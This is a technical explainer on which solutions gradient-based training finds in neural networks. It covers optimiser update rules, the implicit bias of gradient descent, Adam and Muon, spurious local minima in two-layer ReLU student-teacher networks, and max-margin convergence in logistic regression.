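# Local optima and implicit bias in deep learning: which solutions training finds

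## Training by gradient descent and why it has many possible end points

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits neural networks to data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function do well on a set of examples. Gradient descent searches in small steps, each based only on the slope of the error at the current weights. It can end at many different points. At some of them, the network still does badly on the examples, although no small change to the weights helps. At many others, the network fits the examples perfectly, but two such networks can behave quite differently on new data. The end point depends on the rule for taking steps, the architecture, the starting weights and the length of the run. Research on local optima is mostly about the end points where the network does badly,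 and research on implicit bias is mostly about which of the perfect fits training reaches.

### Networks, losses and gradient steps

The simplest network is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A deep network stacks many such sums in layers. Each layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a matrix of weights and passes every sum through a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The arrangement of the layers is the network's architecture. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label, and a language model takes in text and outputs a score for each possible next word.

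Training is meant to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training data. The loss can be, for instance, half the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples. Plotted against all the weights, the loss forms a surface, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height.

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is the list of its slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight alone grows. Gradient descent repeats one operation:

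w ← w − η·∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and η for the step size, or learning rate. Every weight moves a little way downhill, and further where the slope is steeper. Some systems learn by maximising a reward R. This is the same task as minimising −R, because flipping the surface upside down turns every peak into a valley at the same spot.

### Where a run can come to rest

The single-weight loss L(w) = w⁴ − 6w³ + 10w² illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its slope is zero at w = 0, 2 and 2.5. At w = 0 the loss is 0, its lowest value anywhere, so this point is the global minimum. At w = 2.5 the loss is about 7.81, which is lower than at any nearby point but far higher than at the global minimum, so this point is a spurious local minimum. Between the two minima, at w = 2, the loss has a local maximum of 8. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the global minimum if it starts below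 2, including at negative values, and reaches w = 2.5 if it starts above 2. These two ranges of starting points are the basins of the two minima.

With more weights, a point of zero slope can also be a saddle point, from which some direction leads down. The surface L = w₁² − w₂² has a saddle point at the origin, where it rises along w₁ and falls along w₂. Saddle points slow training because the gradient near them is small, but a slight push in a downward direction lets the descent resume. A plateau is a region where the gradient is zero or close to it. For instance, if a ReLU neuron receives a negative sum on every training example, it always outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the loss.

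We can tell these cases apart using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At a point of zero gradient, all-positive eigenvalues mean a local minimum, and a negative eigenvalue means the loss decreases in some direction. A zero eigenvalue means the loss is flat to second order in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the point's sharpness, which matters in the debate over flat minima in image classifiers. Flat directions are common in overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the training data. The global minima of these networks often form connected sets of zero loss, in which case a basin leads to a set instead of a single point.

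### The update rules of SGD, Adam and Muon

Computing the gradient over all the data for every step is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses the gradient g of a small random batch of examples:

w ← w − η·g

The step is a noisy version of the full gradient step. Many practitioners add momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next.

Adam treats each weight separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it by two running averages and a division, all carried out weight by weight:

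m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m′ / (√v′ + ε)

The first average, m, tracks the recent gradient and the second, v, its recent square. Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam uses the corrected values m′ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v′ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t. The stability constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. In plain terms, Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's own gradient, so a weight on a steep slope and a weight on a gentle one move about equally far. Without the averages and without ε, only the sign of each slope survives:

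w ← w − η·sign(g)

This is sign descent, a useful stand-in for Adam in calculations.

Muon, which dates from 2024, works on whole weight matrices. Let M be the running average of the gradient for a weight matrix W. A singular value decomposition writes M as U·S·Vᵀ, a sum of simple patterns whose strengths, the singular values, stand on the diagonal of S. In its idealised form Muon drops the strengths and keeps the patterns:

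W ← W − η·U·Vᵀ

If the gradient contains one pattern at strength 10 and another at strength 0.1, plain gradient descent moves a hundred times further along the first, while Muon moves equally far along both. Practical implementations approximate U·Vᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

The idealised versions of all three optimisers are steepest descent with different measures of step length. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes steepest descent as choosing the step v that minimises ⟨∇L, v⟩ + ½‖v‖². The first term favours going downhill, and the second penalises long steps. Ordinary Euclidean length gives gradient descent. Measuring a step by its largest entry in absolute value gives sign descent, up to an overall scale. Measuring it by the largest singular value of a matrix (the spectral norm) gives Muon's direction,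 and *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) also interprets Muon this way.

Any of these rules can include weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, for some small λ. This shrinks the weights slightly and so favours solutions with small weights. For plain SGD, it is equivalent to adding the penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the two methods differ under Adam, because Adam's division also scales the penalty's gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less. The variant AdamW applies weight decay outside the division, so all weights shrink at the same rate.

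### Preferences among perfect fits

Weight decay is a form of explicit regularisation, a penalty or rule added deliberately to favour some solutions. Inductive bias is the broader term for anything that leads a learning system to one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Both the architecture and explicit regularisation contribute to it. Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from the training procedure itself rather than from a term in the loss.

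*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) did much to establish implicit bias as a research subject. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They then trained the same networks again with random labels, so that nothing in a picture could help predict its label. A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 weights and no explicit regularisation, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures in both cases. On new pictures, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is chance level for ten classes. The researchers used the same optimiser settings for both, and the random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit. On ImageNet, with more than a million training pictures in 1,000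 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

This was a problem for the standard account of generalisation, the ability to do about as well on new data as on the training data. On that account, a model generalises because it belongs to a class too limited to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs the argument against it. If the class of functions had been simple in effect, random labels would have produced a high training error, but they produced almost none. Explicit regularisation also explained little of the generalisation. Random cropping of the pictures and weight decay together raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a small gain compared with how far 85.75% already was above chance. The size of the network cannot explain the difference between the two runs, because it was the same in both.

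Many weight settings fit the true labels, and some of them must be terrible on new pictures, yet training had found a good one. Zhang and colleagues looked for a clue in linear models, where SGD started at zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. They acknowledged that this explains little, since small weights don't guarantee good results on new data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing how they preprocessed the pictures cut the test error of such a solution from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390. The puzzle was still central a decade later, when Min, MacDonald and Vidal organised their review, *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias, and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, around why gradient descent finds a global minimum at all, why that minimum generalises, and why large learning rates help.

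### A regression with two weights

The selection of one perfect fit among many is easiest to follow in a model small enough for hand calculation. Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, the input (1, 2) with target 5. The model fits it whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. A whole line of weights does so, including (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (−95, 50). With the loss L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is

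∇L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)·(1, 2)

The gradient is a multiple of (1, 2) whatever the weights are. If training starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10), so the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5. The second step moves them to (0.75, 1.5), where the output is 3.75. Each step halves the error, and the weights converge to (1, 2). They stay on the line through the origin in the direction (1, 2), which meets the line of solutions at a right angle. The solution (1, 2) is therefore the one nearest to the origin, with the smallest Euclidean norm, √5 or about 2.24.

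Sign descent uses only the signs of the slopes. Both are negative, so it raises both weights by the same amount and moves along (1, 1) until 3w = 5, reaching (5/3, 5/3). (With a fixed step size it would oscillate around that point, so the steps have to shrink for it to settle.) The Euclidean norm there is about 2.36, slightly larger than before, but the largest weight is 1.67 instead of 2, which is the lowest value any solution can achieve.

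Adam with ε set to zero follows the same diagonal. The second entry of the gradient is always twice the first, so the second entries of m′ and √v′ are also twice the first. Dividing m′ by √v′ cancels this factor, so both weights always take the same step. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove more generally that if X holds the training inputs and y the targets, and some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) fits the data exactly, then Adam without ε, started at zero, converges to that multiple. Muon goes to (1, 2) instead, because a matrix with one row has only one singular value and so there is nothing to equalise.

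The end point also depends on the starting point and on how the model is written. From (3, 0), gradient descent again moves along (1, 2) and stops at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that start. Zhao considers a variant in which each weight is the square of another number and gradient descent acts on those numbers. A weight then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so small weights tend to stay small while the one with the steeper slope grows much faster. If the starting values are equal, the end point approaches the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights, here (0, 2.5), as those values shrink towards zero.

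| Procedure | End point | Training loss | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Sign descent, or Adam with ε = 0, from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 0 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Gradient descent on squared weights, tiny equal start | close to (0, 2.5) | 0 | close to 0 |

None of the outputs in the last column is the correct one, because the single training example doesn't determine the output on (1, 0). That output depends on the training procedure. Curvature doesn't distinguish the four solutions, since the Hessian is the same at every point, with eigenvalues 5 and 0. With weight decay, gradient descent ends at the same point from any start. For λ = 0.1 that point is near (0.98, 1.96), and it approaches (1, 2) as λ goes to zero. In this model, gradient descent from zero also reaches (1, 2) without an explicit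 penalty, because of its implicit bias.

Gunasekar and colleagues show that when gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution nearest its starting point, whatever the step size. Optimisers based on other measures of length do not always find the smallest solution by their own measure. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with three weights and two training examples, in which the end point depends on the step size and is not the smallest solution even when the steps become infinitely small. The result for sign descent above holds partly because there is only one example to fit.

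The same mechanism can do far more harm than the gap between 1 and 1.67 suggests, as a classification problem built by Wilson and colleagues shows. The first feature of every example equals its label, +1 or −1. Two further features are always 1, and each example also has a few features that occur in no other example. Suppose positive examples are in the majority. Adam, again without ε, gives all the features it uses weights of equal size, so on a new example the two constant features outweigh the informative one and the answer is always "positive". When the classes are nearly balanced, that is wrong almost half the time. SGD gives the informative feature enough weight to make no errors. Both fit the training data perfectly. The construction is deliberately extreme, but it proves that optimizers that fit the training data equally well can differ greatly on new examples. The paper's practical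 advice, to think twice before using adaptive methods, was not widely followed. AdamW, an adaptive method, became the standard choice for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make the general argument that the optimiser changes what kind of solution training finds, as well as how fast, and that people should design optimisers with the desired kind in mind. They recount that early sceptics doubted that local steps could find good solutions on such irregular surfaces. When large networks trained well anyway, researchers came to think of training as a convex problem, a single bowl in which optimisers differ only in how fast they reach the bottom. In one of the paper's demonstrations, small networks learned handwritten digits two classes at a time. Accuracy on the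 earlier classes fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, an optimiser that also takes account of how the gradients of different weights vary together, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not solve the problem. They present such examples as closer to thought experiments than to proof, which seems right for networks of that size. The two-weight regression supports their thesis, but it also shows that a convex loss need not have a single lowest point. Convexity rules out spurious local minima, but the spare weight creates a whole line of global minima, so different optimisers can still reach different solutions.

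If a training run ends with a high training loss, the optimiser got stuck or ran out of time, and a different starting point, a larger network or another optimiser may reach a lower loss. If the loss is low but the model behaves in unwanted ways, training has succeeded in reducing the loss, so reducing it further won't fix the behaviour.

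## A small network that gets stuck: local minima in two-layer ReLU networks

A spurious local minimum is one possible reason training stops at a high loss, but proving that one exists in a large network is very hard. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) proved that they exist in networks with as few as six neurons. Gradient descent sometimes got stuck even though these networks could have fitted their targets perfectly. Researchers still dispute how much this matters for larger networks.

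### The student and the teacher

A fixed network, the teacher, produces the targets, and a second network, the student, learns to match them. The teacher has k ReLU neurons and the student has n. Each neuron takes the inner product of its weight vector with the input and applies the ReLU, and the network adds up the results. There are no biases (constants added before the ReLU) and no output weights. The inputs x are lists of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If the student's weight vectors are w₁, …, wₙ and the teacher's are v₁, …, vₖ, training has to minimise

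F(w₁, …, wₙ) = ½·E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x))²]

where E is the average over all possible inputs. The teacher's vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so they can serve as the coordinate axes, and teacher neuron j then simply outputs ReLU(xⱼ). A student with n = k reaches zero loss by copying the teacher's vectors in any order.

This set-up rules out the usual explanations for a poor fit. The student is large enough, the targets contain no noise, and the loss averages over every input, so a lack of data can't be the cause. Several researchers had hoped to prove that such a problem has no spurious minima.

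The average also has an exact formula. For two weight vectors w and v at an angle θ,

E[ReLU(w·x)·ReLU(v·x)] = ‖w‖·‖v‖·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ) / 2π

and F is a sum of such terms. A computer can therefore work out the loss, its gradient and its Hessian without sampling any inputs.

### Proving that a minimum is there

No known formula gives the points where the gradient is zero, and a computer run only ever gets close to one. Safran and Shamir therefore proved that a true minimum must lie very near the point where a run had stopped:

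1. They ran gradient descent from a random start with a step size of 0.1 until the gradient for each neuron had a length of at most 10⁻⁹. Let ε be a bound on the length of the whole gradient.
2. They computed a lower bound λ on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and checked that it was positive, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction.
3. They computed an upper bound B on the third derivative nearby, which limits how fast the curvature can change.
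4. They combined the three numbers. A move of length t in any direction changes the loss by at least −εt + ½λt² − ⅙Bt³. Extremely close to the point, the gradient term could still make this negative, but slightly further out the curvature term outweighs it. The point therefore has a small sphere around it on which the loss is higher than at the centre. Somewhere inside the sphere the loss has a lowest point, and that is a local minimum.
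5. They showed that the loss cannot drop to zero within so small a sphere, so the minimum is spurious.

When ε is tiny, the radius of the sphere is roughly 2ε/λ. In the six-neuron case, λ was about 0.0047, and the minimum lies within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ of the computed point and has a loss of at least 0.02508. Rounding errors could have invalidated the argument, so the final checks used arithmetic with a guaranteed number of correct digits.

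The proof covers every size n = k from 6 to 20. It also holds for inputs with more dimensions than the teacher has neurons. If the dimension is high enough, it holds for almost all randomly drawn teachers too, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular and equal in length. Below six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum, which suggests but doesn't prove that networks this small have no non-global local minima.

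### How often gradient descent gets stuck

A minimum can exist without any run ending there, so Safran and Shamir also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20. The table shows the share of runs that ended next to a verified spurious minimum.

| Teacher neurons (k) | Student with n = k | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
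| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

One extra student neuron almost eliminates the problem when the teacher has ten neurons, but about half of the runs still get stuck when it has 19. No run with two or more extra neurons got stuck, but the experiment stopped at n = 20, and the rising failure rate with one extra neuron is a reason to expect that some runs would get stuck at larger sizes. Even so, adding neurons works better than restarting. With k = 18, it would take 29 independent runs of the equal-sized student to have a 95% chance of at least one success, while none of the 1,000 runs with two extra neurons got stuck.

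The stuck students still approximated the teacher fairly well. Depending on network size, the average loss at the minima was between 0.02 and 0.033 for students the same size as the teacher and between 0.016 and 0.038 for students with one extra neuron. For the six-neuron student, this is a typical error of about 0.22, while the teacher's output has a standard deviation of about 1.43. A practitioner who didn't know that zero loss was possible might well accept such a result.

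### What the stuck neurons are doing

Three of the 1,000 six-neuron runs got stuck, all at the same solution apart from the order of the neurons. Each row below is the weight vector of one student neuron.

| Neuron | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6015 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 |
| B | 0.3080 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
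| C | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| D | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| E | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 |
| F | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 |

Neurons B to F are close to copies of five teacher neurons. Neuron A would need to match the remaining teacher neuron, which outputs ReLU(x₁), but it points in the negative x₁ direction. The other five compensate by leaning towards positive x₁, each by 0.308.

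Two inputs show how well the other five neurons offset neuron A. When x₁ = 1 and everything else is zero, the teacher outputs 1. Neuron A is off and the other five output 0.308 each, so the student outputs 1.54. When x₁ = −1, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 0.60, all from neuron A. The student's output is too high both times, but it rises by 0.94 between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, close to the correct rise of 1. If neuron A turned slightly towards the correct direction, the others would lean too far. If the others straightened slightly, they would offset neuron A too little. The Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, so no combination of small changes reduces the loss either.

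Larger networks can have several such backward neurons. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted the minima into families by the number of backward neurons, which they call anti-aligned. Each family has its own loss level, so the final losses of many runs cluster at a few values. The researchers computed these levels from equations for the overlaps between weight vectors and then simulated 10,000 starts for a teacher with 17 neurons:

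| End of the run | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| One backward neuron | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Two backward neurons | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Three backward neurons | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four backward neurons | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

(The columns for 17 and 18 neurons do not add up to 100% because some runs ended in none of these classes.)

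Adding one neuron removes the whole family of minima with a single backward neuron, because an idle neuron added to a stuck network can start to grow in a direction that lowers the loss. The old minimum then becomes a saddle point. Huang and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir with the proof that mild widening has this effect. Huang and colleagues add that minima with two or more backward neurons can persist. These are new arrangements in which the extra neuron takes part, rather than old minima with an idle neuron attached.

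The last column also qualifies the earlier finding that no runs got stuck with two extra neurons. Huang and colleagues found that 36 runs in 10,000 (0.36%) did, which would be only three or four in a batch of 1,000. The exact share is uncertain, because the paper's comparison of optimisers gives a success rate of 77.50% for gradient descent at the same sizes, well below 99.63%. Both success rates are far above the 13% for an equal-sized student.

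### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Some theorems rule out bad local minima in larger networks, and others prove that they exist. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no ReLU in between. He proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared loss is a global minimum, whatever the depth and width. He extended the result to ReLU networks only by assuming that paths through the network are active at random, independently of the input. In real ReLU networks the input determines which paths are active, and the conclusion is false for the stuck six-neuron student.

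Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, disproved a long-accepted theorem that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious minima if it has at least as many neurons as training examples. They constructed spurious minima in networks of any depth and width for nearly all smooth activation functions (the functions that take the place of the ReLU), provided there are at least three training examples and the last hidden layer has at least two neurons.

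Their result for smooth activations has two restrictions. The targets must be specially chosen for the inputs, although they relaxed this to a range of targets for one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks with a single input. The number of examples must also exceed roughly half the square of the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values each, so the data set would need about 4.7 million images instead of 50,000. The result for ReLU networks is stronger. If every hidden layer is wider than the input, it holds for almost any data that the network can fit but a linear model cannot.

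*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) goes further for activation functions that contain a straight segment, such as the ReLU. It shows that if the target is not a linear function plus a constant, networks of any depth whose hidden layers have width two or more have a continuum of spurious minima. One can construct such a minimum by giving every neuron a bias so large that its sum is positive on all the training inputs. Each ReLU then leaves its input unchanged, so the network behaves like a linear one, and its weights can be set to the best linear fit. A small change to the weights keeps every neuron in its straight segment, so the network stays linear and cannot improve. The minimum is spurious because larger changes could make the network nonlinear and fit the target better.

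The theorems concern whether local minima with a high loss exist, not whether training reaches them, so they are consistent with the experience that wide networks seldom stop at a high training loss. The image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues, for example, fitted even random labels. A standard random start leaves some neurons on and others off for each input. To reach the minimum of Christof and Kowalczyk, training would have to move every neuron into its straight segment while lowering the loss, which is unlikely in a wide network.

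For extremely wide networks, researchers have proved that gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum. As Ding and colleagues point out, these proofs require far more neurons than practical networks have, and they cover cases where the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network trains much like a linear one. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, instead simplified the network to one input and one hidden layer, and trained only biases. The loss surface still has many spurious minima. For certain random starts, however, they proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps avoids all the bad ones with high probability, and that the final loss approaches zero as the width grows. In their simulations, ordinary SGD and Adam on networks with up to five layers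 also ended at points that were not global minima but had nearly the same loss. If this is typical, wide networks do not have to find a global minimum to train well.

Width also changes the shape of the loss surface. A closed basin is a bounded region of weight settings with higher loss all around it. It is called bad if it contains no global minimum. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) proves that there are no bad closed basins if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, for any continuous activation function and the usual convex losses. With that many neurons, a tiny change to the earlier weights can typically make the layer's outputs on the different examples linearly independent. The output weights alone can then fit any targets, and because the loss is convex in those weights, a downhill path leads to a perfect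 fit. The paper also gives counterexamples for narrower networks. The required width is large but realistic. Li and colleagues note that some image classifiers had between one and three million neurons in their widest layer, for about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures.

However, a spurious minimum can lie on a flat stretch rather than in a closed basin. Li and colleagues give the example L = (1 − uv²)², which has a spurious minimum with loss 1 at u = −1, v = 0. If v moves to 0.1, the loss rises slightly to 1.02, and raising u to 100 then lowers it steadily to zero. Gradient descent from (−1, 0.1) instead mainly shrinks v and comes to rest near (−0.9975, 0), with the loss back at 1. So training can fail even when a downhill path to zero loss exists from almost every starting point.

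Li and colleagues also include a theorem that limits what their result can explain. It states that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with trainable output weights has no closed basins at any width. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output the same, so every solution belongs to an unbounded set with equal loss. The absence of closed basins therefore cannot distinguish wide networks of this kind from narrow ones. Safran and Shamir's student network has no output weights to rescale, so its minima can be isolated points.

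### A minimum that extra width does not remove

Spurious minima can persist at any student width, although the experiments with one or two extra neurons might suggest that enough width always removes them. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed an example with two inputs in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. The teacher has three neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, and its output weights are all 1. The student's output weights are trainable, and at every student width from three upwards, the loss has a spurious minimum where they are all positive. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found no traps below six neurons, because the teacher's weight vectors in those experiments were perpendicular.

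The construction starts from an isolated minimum of the three-neuron student. It splits one neuron into several copies that point the same way and divides the output weight among them, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Turning any of these copies raises the loss, so the extra neurons are redundant. In many other networks, the copies could lower the loss by turning apart. The researchers also proved that if a student has two inputs and positive output weights, then at any point of zero gradient its neurons point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. The limit here is six, even for a student with a thousand neurons. Li and colleagues' result does not apply because averaging over all Gaussian inputs amounts to training on infinitely many examples.

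A change to the architecture does remove this minimum. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the neurons and adds it to the output, in this case as a linear term b·x with trainable weights b. Its effect follows from splitting the ReLU into a V-shaped part and a straight part:

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z

A neuron that points backwards has the correct V-shaped part, but its straight part has the wrong sign. Without a skip connection, other neurons have to tilt to correct the straight part, as in the stuck six-neuron student. In that student, errors in the straight part account for only about 2% of the loss, and the distorted V-shapes account for the rest. With a skip connection, b can correct the straight part, so the neurons only have to match the V-shapes. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, with a skip connection, every local minimum with non-negative output weights has zero loss if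 the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane.

The planar condition excludes the six-neuron teacher. The researchers conjecture that the condition is unnecessary, but their proof depends on the order of directions around a circle, and they know of no substitute in higher dimensions. The result also does not extend to skip connections in general. Christof and Kowalczyk note that their own construction can be adapted to residual networks, which have skip connections throughout. That construction needs biases and bounded inputs to keep every neuron in its straight segment. The network of Zimmermann and colleagues has no biases and receives Gaussian inputs, so every active neuron is on for only half of the inputs. The theorems also do not show how often gradient descent would end at the surviving minimum,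 so its practical importance is unknown.

### Telling a minimum from a saddle point or a plateau

A flat loss curve is weak evidence of a local minimum. Consider the loss L = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², a deep linear network with one weight per layer. At the origin the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5. If all three weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, the loss takes about 1,000 steps to halve, and for most of that time it hardly moves. From 0.001 it takes about 10,000 steps. Yet there is no spurious minimum, only a saddle point at the origin. (Some networks pass several saddle points in turn, which matters for the preference for low-rank solutions.)

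All the Hessian's eigenvalues at the origin are zero, so we can't use them to identify this saddle point. With only two weights, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a Hessian with eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the origin, and a run from 0.01 halves the loss in about 45 steps. Kawaguchi proved more generally that every saddle point in a linear network with one hidden layer has a direction of negative curvature, while deeper linear networks also have saddle points without one.

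A practitioner with a stalled run can first compute the gradient over the whole training set, not just a small batch. If this gradient is clearly not zero, the run has not reached a minimum, and the step size may be too large to settle or too small to make visible progress. If the gradient is close to zero, the practitioner can then check the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which standard numerical methods can estimate without writing out the matrix. A clearly negative value means a saddle point, and a clearly positive one means a local minimum nearby. In practice many eigenvalues are close to zero, partly because of the rescaling of ReLU neurons, and then curvature can't show whether the run is near a minimum or a saddle point.

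A more direct test is to disturb the weights slightly and resume training. Huang and colleagues did this at their stuck points, with 20 random disturbances followed by 1,000 steps of gradient descent. In the equal-sized network, the weights stayed within 0.001 of the original point after small disturbances. After they added an idle neuron, even very small disturbances led the weights away, which showed that the point had become unstable. The test can mislead when the weights escape slowly, as in the three-weight example, so it helps to repeat it with longer runs.

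Comparing the stalled loss with the losses of the best constant prediction and the best linear fit can help explain why training stalled. If it matches the constant, a whole layer may have switched off, and counting the neurons that output zero on every example can check this. If it matches the linear fit, each neuron may be staying on one linear piece of its ReLU for all the examples. More training can eventually move a run off a plateau, but it doesn't help at a true minimum. A low training loss rules out this kind of failure, but a network that fits the training data perfectly can still do badly on new data.

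## A linear classifier: which separating line the optimiser picks

A linear classifier can't get stuck if a straight line separates its training data, because its loss surface has no point of zero slope. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no minimum and the weights never converge. The separating line does converge, however, to a position that depends on the optimiser.

### Why the weights grow without end

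The classifier computes w·x and answers "plus" if the result is positive and "minus" if it is negative. To treat both classes alike, we can multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1. After this flip, every training example xᵢ should get a positive score w·xᵢ. The data are separable if some weight vector w* achieves this. Logistic regression minimises

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−w·xᵢ))

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, first show that no finite weights minimise this loss. From any point, a small move in the direction w* raises every score, which lowers every term of the sum, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if all the scores go to infinity. The loss therefore tends to zero while the weights grow without limit.

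Doubling the weights w doubles every score but doesn't change any predicted class. Classification depends only on the direction of w, so we want to know which direction w approaches as it grows.

### How the nearest examples take over

When the scores are large, log(1 + exp(−s)) is almost the same as exp(−s), and each step of gradient descent follows

−∇L ≈ Σᵢ exp(−w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

Each example pulls the weights towards itself, and the pull shrinks exponentially as its score rises. Suppose the direction of the weights settles, so that w ≈ g·u for a fixed vector u and a growing number g. The pull of example i is then exp(−g·(u·xᵢ)). If u·x is 1 for one example and 3 for another, the first is nearer to the boundary, and at g = 5 its pull is about 22,000 times stronger. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary, called the support vectors, have a noticeable effect on the weights.

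From then on, every step is a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients. The weights grow without limit, so these steps outweigh the starting point and everything that happened early in training. Let ŵ be the final direction, scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly 1. Then

ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢ·xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless ŵ·xᵢ = 1

These conditions make ŵ the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Any other vector w that does so satisfies w·ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ = ŵ·ŵ, so it cannot be shorter than ŵ. An example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, so ŵ puts the nearest example as far from the boundary as possible. Gradient descent therefore approaches the boundary with the maximum margin, where the margin is the distance to the nearest example. The support vector machine, an older method, maximises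 the margin explicitly, whereas the loss here has no term for it.

The argument assumed that the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small fixed step size:

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The logarithm appears because a support vector contributes about exp(−log t) = 1/t to the gradient at these weights, and log t also grows by about 1/t per step. An example with ŵ·x = 3 contributes only about 1/t³, which adds up to a finite amount over the whole run. Reaching the maximum margin depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses that fall off more slowly, like a power of the score, don't lead to it.

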